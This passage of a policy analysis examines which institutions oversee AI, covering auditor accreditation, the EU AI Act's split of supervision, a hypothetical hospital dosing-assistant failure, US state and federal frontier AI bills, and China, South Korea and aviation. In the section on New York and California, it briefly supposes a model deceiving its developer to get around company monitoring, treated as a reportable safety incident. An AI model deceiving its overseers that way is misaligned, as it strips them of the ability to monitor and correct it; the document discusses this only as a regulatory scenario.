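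An accrediting body can have integrity problems of its own. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gave the accounting firm KPMG confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had hired some of these employees and was trying to improve its inspection results. Frontier AI has far fewer experts than accounting, so an accreditor would probably exchange staff with auditors and developers even more often.

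The PCAOB also has an advantage that an AI accreditor would lack, because its inspectors can compare an audit with long-established accounting rules and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An AI accreditor could check whether an evaluator tested what it claimed to have tested, but experts have not agreed on which tests would show that a frontier model is safe.

### When the law relies on a private finding

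These regimes all give legal effect to a private finding. A notified body's certificate allows a product onto the EU market. A finding by one of Boeing's representatives counted towards the FAA's approval of a plane, and a certificate under SB 813 would have helped a developer in court. Because the law would treat these private judgements much like official ones, an authority has to choose who can make them, whether the law regulates a product, a model or a company.

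The history of American product testing supports this explanation. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical equipment for insurers in the 1890s, and depended mainly on its reputation. The federal workplace safety agency later barred employers from using certain equipment unless a recognised laboratory had approved it. At first the agency's rules named Underwriters Laboratories and one other organisation, but in 1988 it set up a programme to examine and recognise laboratories. The government now needed a fair way to decide whose approval counted, even though the equipment had not changed.

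The EU's Digital Services Act is one of several existing laws that are harder to explain. It requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, yet no authority accredits the auditors. Instead, the law requires auditors to have proven expertise and bars them from accepting a fee that depends on the result or having sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months. These audits also matter for AI, because the EU makes them part of the first step in assessing AI built into a large platform. A favourable audit doesn't stop the Commission from investigating. The Commission supervises only a few dozen platforms, so its staff can read every report and discount a bad one.

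New York City requires a bias audit before an employer uses certain hiring software, and it doesn't accredit auditors either. The lack of accreditation is more of a problem here because the audit is mandatory, but the city sets no maximum level of bias, so the software can't fail. Groves and colleagues interviewed people working in this system for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found disagreement about who should count as an independent auditor. If the city added a pass mark, employers would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor, and the lack of accreditation would matter much more.

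Providers' own declarations under the EU AI Act are another exception. A company can put its hiring software on the market by declaring that the software complies, so its private judgement has legal effect without accreditation. But the company doesn't claim to be independent, and an accrediting body could hardly certify that it is, since it is judging its own product. The company remains responsible for the product, and a market surveillance authority can challenge the declaration later.

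Auditors and certifiers need an accrediting body when the law lets their findings replace an official decision or protect a company from one. If their findings only give officials more information, rules on independence may be enough, provided that officials have time to check the auditors' work.

| Regime | Regulated object | Effect of the private finding | Who approves the private checker |
|---|---|---|---|
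| Notified bodies under the EU AI Act | Product | Allows sale | National notifying authority |
| Boeing's representatives | Product | Counts towards FAA approval | The FAA |
| SB 813, as proposed | Model | Defence in a lawsuit | State attorney general |
| Audits under the Digital Services Act | Company | Informs the Commission | Nobody in advance |
| New York City's bias audits | Use | Allows use, whatever the result | Nobody |
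| White House accord | Developer | None in law | Nobody |

New York is the clearest mismatch in the table because the law there requires an audit before the software can be used. The city avoids some of the difficulty by requiring a measurement and leaving the public to judge it. That works only if auditors report the measurement honestly, and the auditors in Gujarat falsified measurements.

Regulating computing power can create the same need. The US export rule of January 2026 requires an independent laboratory to confirm the performance of certain chips before a company can ship them to China. If that result helps decide whether a shipment is lawful, the Commerce Department has to be able to reject a laboratory it doesn't trust. A short list of approved laboratories and a few engineers could be enough, because a chip's performance is easy to measure again. Accrediting evaluators of frontier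 models would require a body with much more expertise, because there is no agreed measurement to repeat.

By this rule, the White House accord doesn't yet need an accrediting body, because its audits give companies no permission or legal protection. That could change even without a new AI statute. A developer facing a lawsuit might present a favourable audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give the auditor's opinion. Mascellino reports that the signatories also accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. If Congress did that before deciding who could be an auditor, it might give legal force to the opinions of whichever firms the companies had hired by 31 December.

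## How do several institutions divide the work on one AI product?

A hospital's AI clinical assistant can be at once a medical device, a system that handles patients' data and a product built on another company's general-purpose model. In the EU, the medical device regulator, the data protection authority and the AI Office could each have a claim to supervise part of it. Most regimes regulate more than one object, so several authorities often have responsibilities for the same product, and a government has to decide which of them does what.

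### Five ways to divide the work

A government can divide the work by what is regulated, with one body supervising models and another supervising the products built on them. Each model then needs only one team of experts, but a problem can involve both the model and the product. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. Sun and colleagues note that the service returned after OpenAI disclosed more information, although the data may have remained embedded in the model.

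Under a division by sector, the medical regulator oversees medical software and the banking supervisor oversees lending software. The boundaries can be odd. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration oversees frozen cheese pizza, but the Department of Agriculture oversees frozen pepperoni pizza.

A government can also divide the work by stage, with one body checking products before sale and another checking them afterwards. For some high-risk AI in the EU, notified bodies do the first check and market surveillance authorities do the second. The second body didn't approve the product, so it may find it easier to admit that the product is dangerous. But developers keep updating AI products, and each major update can require another pre-sale check.

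Institutions can divide the work by task, so that one body examines and another decides. The European Medicines Agency assesses many new medicines and recommends whether to allow them, but the European Commission grants the authorisation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can only recommend changes, which the aviation regulator is free to ignore. This division leaves the board free to criticise the regulator.

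Finally, a central body can lend experts to other supervisors. The EU's scientific panel mainly advises the AI Office, but national authorities can call on it too, and may have to pay for the help. This means the 27 member countries don't each have to hire a full set of specialists. A national authority still needs enough knowledge to recognise when it needs the panel.

### Who supervises what in the EU

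The EU AI Act uses all five methods. The European Commission's *Article 74* sets out which national body acts as market surveillance authority for each kind of high-risk system. If EU safety law already covers a product, such as a medical device or a toy, the authority that checks the product also checks the AI in it.

Financial supervisors are responsible for AI that banks and insurers sell or use, but only if it is directly connected to their financial services. The bank's loan assistant clearly meets this condition, but the software the bank uses to sort job applications probably doesn't, so a different authority would supervise that software.

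To oversee AI used in policing, border control, courts and elections, a country must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions, including independence. Many users of this AI are part of the state, and an ordinary ministry might hesitate to find fault with them.

| AI system | Usual supervisor |
|---|---|
| Part of a medical device, toy or other product under the listed safety laws | The authority that already checks the product |
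| Directly connected to a bank's or insurer's financial services | The financial supervisor |
| High-risk AI for police, borders, courts or elections | The data protection authority or an equally independent body |
| Used by EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Made by the same company or group as its general-purpose model, or part of a very large online platform | The AI Office, with exceptions |
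| Other high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Whichever authority the country chooses |

A country can depart from the rules on products and finance if it makes sure that the authorities coordinate.

The exceptions to the AI Office's role mainly cover systems that already have a specialised supervisor, as the European Union explains in its notes to the Digital Omnibus. The device authority therefore still supervises a clinical assistant sold as a medical device, even if an AI company built the entire product.

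The European Commission's *Article 75* describes how the national authorities and the AI Office pass work to each other. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the office to obtain it. The office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The office must notify a country's authority before withdrawing a system from that country's market. It can also borrow national investigators, if their employer agrees, or ask a national authority to carry out an inspection for it, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

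Sharing information is harder when two laws apply. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms. According to the European Union's notes, it needs the company's agreement to use what it learns under one law to enforce the other. A company under investigation has little reason to agree, so officials may have to ask for the same documents twice.

The European Artificial Intelligence Board is supposed to keep enforcement consistent. The board has one representative from each member state, and one of them chairs it. The AI Office runs the secretariat and attends meetings without a vote. The board shares expertise, gives advice on the Act, and has a permanent subgroup in which market surveillance authorities can compare cases. It can support joint investigations, but only if the authorities concerned want its help.

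The board can't give anyone orders. If a Spanish authority considers a tutoring program high-risk and an Irish one doesn't, the board can discuss the program and publish an opinion, but neither authority has to follow it.

### Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act for its regulators to apply together, but four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the ICO and Ofcom founded it in 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. They use it to plan joint projects, share research and discuss where their rules conflict.

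The forum can save companies time. In 2024 it began a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub, which let a company with a new product ask all four regulators a question and get a single informal answer. A firm building a financial chatbot, for example, could ask about data protection and financial rules at once. The answer didn't replace legal advice or stop any regulator from investigating later.

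Cooperation also helps when regulators want different things. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which track people across websites, from its Chrome browser. The change would have improved privacy, which the ICO protects, but it might also have strengthened Google's position in advertising, which worried the CMA. The two regulators worked on the case together, and in 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding promises from Google about how it would make the change. The CMA's powers under competition law made the promises binding, as the forum had no legal powers of its own.

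The forum can't make rules, fine a company or force a member to act. It has no remit of its own, so it can't fill a gap between its members' remits. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving it a statutory basis, but the government did not adopt the recommendation.

It is also limited by its membership, which doesn't include the regulators of medicines, hospitals and discrimination. If a hospital's AI system went wrong, the ICO would be the only member with an obvious role, and only if the fault involved personal data.

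### When a clinical assistant starts giving unsafe advice

Suppose in 2029 an EU hospital uses an AI assistant that reads patients' notes and suggests drug doses. A medical software company sells the assistant as a medical device and runs it on an AI company's general-purpose model. The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices have applied since August 2028, and the model poses "systemic risk" under the Act.

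The AI company updates the model. The software company tests the new version on its usual cases, which include few people with kidney disease, and starts using it. The assistant then starts suggesting doses that are too high for people with kidney disease, and one patient becomes seriously ill.

If a hospital's AI assistant began suggesting strange doses, a pharmacist would probably notice first. The AI company may see the requests its model receives, but it doesn't see the patients. The software company might notice doctors rejecting more of the assistant's suggestions, if it collects that information. If 40 hospitals each saw one strange dose in a month, each could blame a typing error, but a software company that received all 40 reports would have good reason to suspect its product.

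| Who | Whom they must tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The software company, then the device authority | Immediately |
| The software company | The device authority, under medical device law | Usually within 15 days, or 10 if a patient dies or unexpectedly becomes seriously ill |
| The AI company | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, if the event counts as a serious incident involving its model |

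According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The hospital must also stop using the assistant if it has reason to think the assistant endangers patients.

The software company would normally make only one report. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, makers of medical devices report an incident under the AI Act only if it breaches laws protecting fundamental rights. If the assistant gave worse advice to patients from one ethnic group, for example, the company might have to report the discrimination under the AI Act and the injury under medical device law.

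This rule weakens a safeguard meant for cases where the provider doesn't respond. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that if a hospital can't reach the provider within 24 hours, the hospital takes on the provider's reporting duties. But for a medical device, those duties don't cover an ordinary wrong dose, so the hospital may not take on any duty to report one. The device authority would then depend on the hospital's first message or on national rules about reporting faulty devices.

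The AI company's duty is the least clear. Latham & Watkins point out that the draft guidance doesn't address incident reports from providers of models with systemic risk. The AI company may not know about an incident unless the software company tells it.

### Who can order a fix?

The device authority can order the software company to correct the assistant or take it off the market. The software company could go back to the old model, if the AI company still offers it, or block advice about kidney patients until it finds the cause. Either step would protect patients without action by the AI Office.

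Finding the cause could take longer. The device authority can examine the assistant, but the relevant change happened inside the model. If neither company gives it enough information, the authority can use the 30-day procedure to get help from the AI Office. If it asks 25 days after the first report, it might not get an answer until day 55. By then, the version that gave the bad advice could be gone if the AI company updates its models monthly. Medical device law requires the software company to inform the authority before altering the device in ways that could hide the cause, but it doesn't stop the AI company from retiring a model.

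The AI Office probably couldn't order the AI company to bring the old version back. The office can act against a model that breaks the Act's rules or poses a systemic risk, and a mistake about kidney doses in one product may not amount to either. The AI company could reply, perhaps fairly, that it never promised a model fit for prescribing drugs and that testing was the software company's job. But if the same update also damaged the advice of a pharmacy app and a poisons hotline, the fault would look more like a problem with the model, and somebody would have to connect the three cases.

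National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents, so it should learn of the injury. But the notification might describe a faulty medical device without mentioning that a model had changed. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that the AI Office or another central body pool the information the AI Act already generates. For this case, the most useful addition would be to have every incident report name the model, its version and the date of its last update.

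Having two laws also has an advantage, according to their analysis. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident but not to report its findings. Medical device law requires a final report, so the device authority would learn the findings.

Small changes to the example would put different institutions in charge. If doctors had asked the AI company's ordinary chatbot about doses, the AI Office would supervise it, and the device authority might have no role unless the company had marketed the chatbot for medical use. Such distinctions are often hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and couldn't conclusively place nearly 40% of them in the Act's risk categories.

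Reed and colleagues would keep the user of an AI system primarily responsible but give the system's suppliers duties that match what they know and control. Here, the AI company might have to announce updates in advance and keep old versions available for a few months, both of which it could do without understanding kidney disease.

### Is overlap worth the cost?

When two authorities' responsibilities overlap, they may ask for the same documents in different formats or fine a company twice for the same conduct. Taylor Wessing describes duplicate incident reports as one of businesses' biggest worries about the AI Act, which is why medical device makers have the simpler rule. Each authority may also assume the other is dealing with a problem.

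In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) examine what happens when the US Congress gives several agencies parts of the same problem. They doubt that merging the agencies is usually the answer, since a merger can sacrifice specialised knowledge and is politically difficult. They prefer to make the agencies coordinate, which they can do by consulting each other, signing agreements about who does what, or writing rules together. Congress can make some of this compulsory.

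Their main example of successful coordination is car regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency limits greenhouse gases from cars, while the Department of Transportation sets fuel economy standards. Burning less fuel helps cars meet both, so in 2010 the agencies issued joint rules that manufacturers could satisfy with one fleet. The case was favourable because the president wanted an agreement and the two goals mostly required the same changes. Freeman had also worked on the agreement in the White House. A device authority and the AI Office might find it harder to agree on what to do about a model that was excellent for most users but bad for one hospital product.

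Landau (1969) defended overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He argued that government offices can back each other up, just as spare systems on an aircraft keep one failure from causing a crash. If the device authority and the AI Office each missed the dosing fault 20% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

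But the two authorities may not be independent. If both rely on the software company's report, and the report leaves out the crucial fact 10% of the time, the chance that both miss the fault rises to 13.6% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04). Adding more authorities that read the same report could never bring that chance below 10%. A separate report from the hospital would help more than a third authority.

The benefit also depends on whether each body can act alone. If both must agree before anyone orders a fix, and each misses the fault 20% of the time, the chance that no fix is ordered is 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), which is worse than with a single authority. But letting either one act alone makes it more likely that a safe product is blocked. If each would wrongly block a safe product 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%.

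Overlap can also protect the public from a regulator that has grown too close to an industry. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, took action against the investment bank Merrill Lynch because its analysts had publicly recommended shares they privately disparaged. He acted before the federal securities regulator, which later joined him in a settlement with ten large firms. Spitzer could do this because he had his own legal powers and obtained the analysts' emails himself. A second authority that had to ask the first for documents would have been much less of a threat.

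Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) qualifies Landau's case. In Ting's model, a second agency helps most when neither agency shares the government's goals. If at least one agency does, each may leave the work to the other, and two agencies can achieve less than one. This is a risk for the clinical assistant because the device authority and the AI Office both want safe products and both have too much to do.

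It would therefore make sense for the hospital to send one form to both authorities and for the device authority to lead, because it can protect patients fastest. If the device authority hadn't decided within a fixed period whether the model was at fault, the AI Office would have to take up that question. The EU's 30-day rule is similar, but the office has to supply information only after the device authority realises that it needs to ask.

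## Do governments that regulate the same object build the same institutions?

If the regulated object determined the institution, governments that regulated the same object would have the same kind of regulator. Laws on frontier developers provide the best test so far, because three US states have passed similar ones and Congress is considering more. Conversely, if one regulator can handle uses, products and models, those objects don't each need their own institution.

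AI laws change so fast that a fixed description soon goes out of date, as *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) points out. In early December 2026, California's law had applied for less than a year, New York's had not yet taken effect, and Congress had passed none of the federal bills.

### Three state laws about the same companies

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The three laws share their scope, definitions and core duties, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. New York originally based its trigger on a model's training cost, but rewrote the act to match California's. Both states now apply their main duties only to developers above SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million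 in annual revenue.

The states chose different bodies to watch these companies. In California, developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. New York put a new office for frontier developers inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the new office and report incidents to it within 72 hours.

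Suppose a model deceives its developer to get around the company's monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York and California both count this as a critical safety incident, so the company would normally have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. California's emergency office knows how to coordinate police, hospitals and utilities if the model does damage outside the company. New York's financial department has more experience asking companies, usually banks, why their internal controls failed. Both agencies would need AI experts to handle the rest of the incident.

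New York's deadline matches an older rule from the same department that gives banks 72 hours to report cyberattacks. The match doesn't show that the institution shaped the duty, because legislators had already settled on 72 hours in June 2025, when they still planned to send the reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

The attorney general enforces the law in both California and New York. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The EU's maximum of 3% would cost the larger developer $600 million. The size of the penalty affects what the enforcer needs. A developer might pay a $1 million fine without contesting it, but it would probably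 fight a $600 million fine in court, and the enforcer would then need experts who could defend its view of the company's safety measures.

Illinois requires outside audits, which California and New York considered and dropped. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reports that New York's legislators removed audits from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. The act now only makes developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators, as California's SB 53 does. All three states regulate much the same companies, so it is the audit duty, rather than the regulated object, that leaves Illinois needing auditors and some way to decide who is qualified to be one.

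Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check their claims. California chose its institutions before it had worked out much of what they would do. It still has to decide how detailed the safety plans should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Ziosi and colleagues also expect the state to need more people who can evaluate models. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which gives the office some of this expertise.

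The duties of frontier developers have converged more than the institutions that oversee them. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under all nine, developers write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The EU's AI Office supervises compliance with these duties, while California relies on its emergency office and attorney general.

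This seems to count against the strong claim that the object determines the institution. But that claim is false only if the different bodies all do the work adequately, and nobody can say yet whether they do. CSIS also points out that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws, so part of the difference between the EU's institutions and California's could come from how much work they have to do.

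### One object, several federal regulators

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed two different regulators for frontier developers within seven weeks. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The draft would have given CAISI a basis in law and a director to oversee its evaluations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

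On 23 July they introduced the part about frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. This version gave the main powers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that the under secretary would make rules, receive incident reports, keep registrations and license private verifiers. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days.

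*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the act creates this office in a single line of its list of definitions. The under secretary would have had to hire a staff and write three sets of rules in less time than agencies often need for one. CAISI at least already existed. Both versions regulated frontier developers, so what they regulated can't explain why the regulator changed.

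The bill also changed which incidents the regulator would hear about. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes that the June draft didn't require actual harm, but left out cases where a model deceives its developer. The July bill covered both deception and theft. An office that hears about every theft needs people who can investigate spies and hackers. It may need them less often if it hears only about thefts that have already hurt someone.

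*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that Congress had by 4 December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

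| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the regulator sits | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Must a developer get approval before release? | No, but the government could block a dangerous model | Yes | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards and the commerce secretary could block them |
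| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

All three bills choose the Commerce Department, but other proposals about the same companies do not. A bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would have large frontier developers report to the Department of Homeland Security, according to her office's summary. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the same department would give shutdown orders, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want a new department for AI, which would have Cabinet rank, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

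Some of these proposals also differ in their duties. Ordering a shutdown in an emergency is a natural role for a department that already deals with attacks on infrastructure, and enforcing a general ban on superintelligence would take far more staff than enforcing a disclosure rule. But Blackburn's bill calls for safety plans and public reports, much like SB 53, and still sends the regular reports to Homeland Security.

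Leaving the state laws in place is a recent choice. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from passing new laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the June draft the best federal framework so far but harmful overall, because it would have displaced so many state laws.

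If a federal law left stronger state laws in place, one developer could answer to the Commerce Department, California's emergency office and New York's financial department at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Three or more institutions in the same country would then regulate the same object, and the legislature would have chosen that arrangement.

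### Private verifiers or government evaluators?

The three federal bills regulate slightly different things. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an assessment was mainly a review of a very large developer's safety plan, governance and monitoring, according to the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. An experienced auditor could do much of that. The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills focus more on checking a model before anyone uses it. These two are easier to compare because they regulate similar things, but MONITOR would leave the evaluation to private verifiers while SAFE AI would give it to the government.

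In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. SAFE AI would also put evaluators inside the companies, but those evaluators would work for the state.

Government evaluators could suit the frontier AI industry because it is so small. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors that has yet to form. Placing 10 government evaluators in each of 8 companies would take 80 people, more than twice the 36 in the EU AI Office's safety unit but still a small agency by American standards. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also favoured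 a federal testing role in the framework she released in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the group that promotes independent verification organisations, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He wants private verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes. Officials could then judge the verifiers without keeping up with every new test.

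*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the government do the checking at first, because no private market for it exists, and gradually hand the work over if a healthy market develops. Under this plan, the regulated object and the duties could stay the same for ten years while the institution changed completely. That would be hard to reconcile with the strong claim, which doesn't allow the state of the market to affect which institutions a law needs.

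Hashim and colleagues report that under SAFE AI, CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or the resources that go into developing its frontier models, and could require a specified level of human oversight. The limit on capability growth would be much harder to leave to a visiting auditor, because somebody has to keep measuring capabilities to enforce it. If a developer improved its models by a year's allowance in three weeks, an annual auditor might discover it eleven months too late. Evaluators who work in the building would have a better chance of catching it in time, whether the government or a private firm employed them.

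Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, which is a serious delay, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency stop orders almost immediately. The July FRONTIER Act allowed too little time, with only six months to write the first rules and an office that didn't yet exist.

Private and public checks have a long record for medical devices, but not for frontier AI. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews the riskiest devices itself, while the EU relies on notified bodies. Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new devices in a *BMJ* study and found safety alerts or recalls for 27% of those that reached the EU market first, compared with 14% of those that reached the US market first.

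The gap can't all be attributed to who did the checking. The two systems also imposed different duties, since the US regulator generally demanded stronger evidence that a device helped patients. Companies may also have launched their less proven devices in Europe first because approval was easier there. Still, the comparison shows that two large governments can regulate the same object through very different institutions for decades, and that the choice of institutions might matter for safety.

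### China: one internet regulator for several objects

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supervises the country's internet, including what people may say on it. It has also become the main regulator for much of Chinese AI, though it is not a dedicated AI agency.

China's rules attach duties to several objects. Since 2022, companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023, generative AI services that could do the same have had to complete a security assessment and register before they open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 302 of these services by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard, companies that build on someone else's foundation model are to choose one that the authorities have registered, which brings models into the system. Since June 2025, organisations that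 store facial recognition data on at least 100,000 people have had to file with the CAC or its provincial offices, which is closer to regulating a use.

Officials' work differs a great deal between these objects. For facial recognition, they need to know what data an organisation keeps and why, while for a chatbot they need to know what it will say. The technical standard asks companies to draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable, so a service could give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. That test may be workable for political content, where one bad answer does limited damage, but it would be a poor test for help with biological weapons, where a single useful answer could cause serious harm.

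Six other government bodies, including the ministries for industry, education and public security, issued the 2023 generative AI rules with the CAC. China's drug regulator deals with AI in medical devices, and its industry ministry approves cars with automated driving. The CAC's responsibilities all concern information, so the kind of harm seems to define its role better than any single regulated object does.

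### South Korea's science ministry

South Korea more deliberately makes one ministry responsible for regulating several objects. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026.

The act imposes duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, loans, healthcare and nuclear power. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label certain output. Developers of advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and send the results to the ministry. In the terms used for other countries' laws, the ministry regulates uses, products and models.

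A bank in Seoul that isn't sure whether its loan assistant counts as high-impact can ask the ministry. That is a question about lending, and the ministry can consult outside experts if necessary. If the bank asks whether the underlying model meets the compute threshold, the question is about how the model was trained. One organisation can handle both inquiries, but they probably need different officials.

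The act also reduces the ministry's work by accepting equivalent steps that companies have already taken under certain sectoral laws, such as those on medical products. The ministry can turn for technical research to the AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024 inside a government-funded research institute. So the single ministry still depends on sectoral supervisors for some uses and on a specialised testing body for the most advanced systems.

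We can't yet tell from South Korea whether this works. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer could easily afford that, so good compliance might reflect the company's concern for its reputation or its wish to stay on good terms with the government.

A 2024 U.S. Senate bill would have created a single office, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud services. Its staff would have needed to trace chip shipments and evaluate models, two jobs that have little in common. The argument for combining them is that a cloud provider's report about a large training run would reach the people responsible for examining the model.

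### Designs, factories and airlines

Aviation has a much longer record of one institution regulating several objects. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, a production certificate to a manufacturer that can build it reliably, and an operating certificate to an airline that can fly it safely. It also licenses pilots and mechanics. An American airline can't carry passengers on a new kind of plane until the necessary approvals are in place.

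The separate certificates catch different failures. The 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 involved a design flaw. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight, and investigators found that the plane had left the factory without four bolts. The approved design included them, so a design review alone would have missed the problem. The FAA responded by auditing Boeing's production and barring the company from increasing its monthly output.

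An airline can also endanger a well-designed and well-built plane. Southwest Airlines flew 46 Boeing 737s in 2006 and 2007 without required inspections for cracks. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty in 2008 and settled for $7.5 million the next year. An FAA supervisor had let the airline keep flying some of the planes after it reported the missed inspections, so even a regulator with the necessary powers can fail to use them.

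Inside the FAA, different offices do these jobs. The Aircraft Certification Service deals mainly with designs and factories, and the Flight Standards Service deals with airlines, pilots and mechanics. The engineer who checks a wing's strength doesn't usually inspect an airline's training records. A single institution can regulate several objects, but it tends to divide the work among its offices by object.

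The EU divides the same work between institutions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency approves aircraft designs for all member states, while national authorities supervise most airlines, as Germany's does with Lufthansa. The duties are similar in the US and the EU, partly because countries have agreed on international standards. Flying on large airlines is very safe in both places.

Aviation regulation is a better counterexample to the strong claim than anything in AI law, because the American and European duties are similar and both systems have worked for decades. It shows that the object doesn't determine whether the work belongs to one body or several. But the bodies in both systems are all aviation regulators with the same kinds of engineers and inspectors, so the comparison doesn't show that a bank supervisor or an attorney general could certify aircraft.

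AI is also less of a single industry than aviation. The FAA's offices can share what they learn because every plane, factory and airline serves the same purpose. If one AI regulator covered a hospital's dosing assistant, an employer's hiring software and a frontier developer's unreleased model, its offices might learn less from each other.

### Which version of the claim survives?

The AI law cases include statutes, proposals and rules about very different things, but they can still be sorted by object and institution. An asterisk marks proposals that no legislature has passed.

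| Regulated object | Body created for AI | Existing regulator or ministry | Attorney general | Private checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | – | British supervisors, South Korea's science ministry, China's CAC | Colorado, Texas | New York City's bias auditors |
| Product or system | EU AI Office, for some systems | EU product authorities, China's CAC | – | EU notified bodies |
| Model | EU AI Office, CAISI under SAFE AI* | South Korea's science ministry | – | Verification organisations under MONITOR* |
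| Developer | New York's new office | California's emergency office | California, New York | Illinois's auditors |
| Computing power | AI Safety Review Office* | US Bureau of Industry and Security | – | Chip-testing laboratories |

No row has only one kind of institution, and the EU AI Office, South Korea's ministry and the CAC each appear in more than one row, so the strong claim is probably false. The AI cases can't settle this by themselves, because many of these bodies have barely started work and some may do it badly. But the evidence from aviation and medical devices makes it unlikely that AI is an exception.

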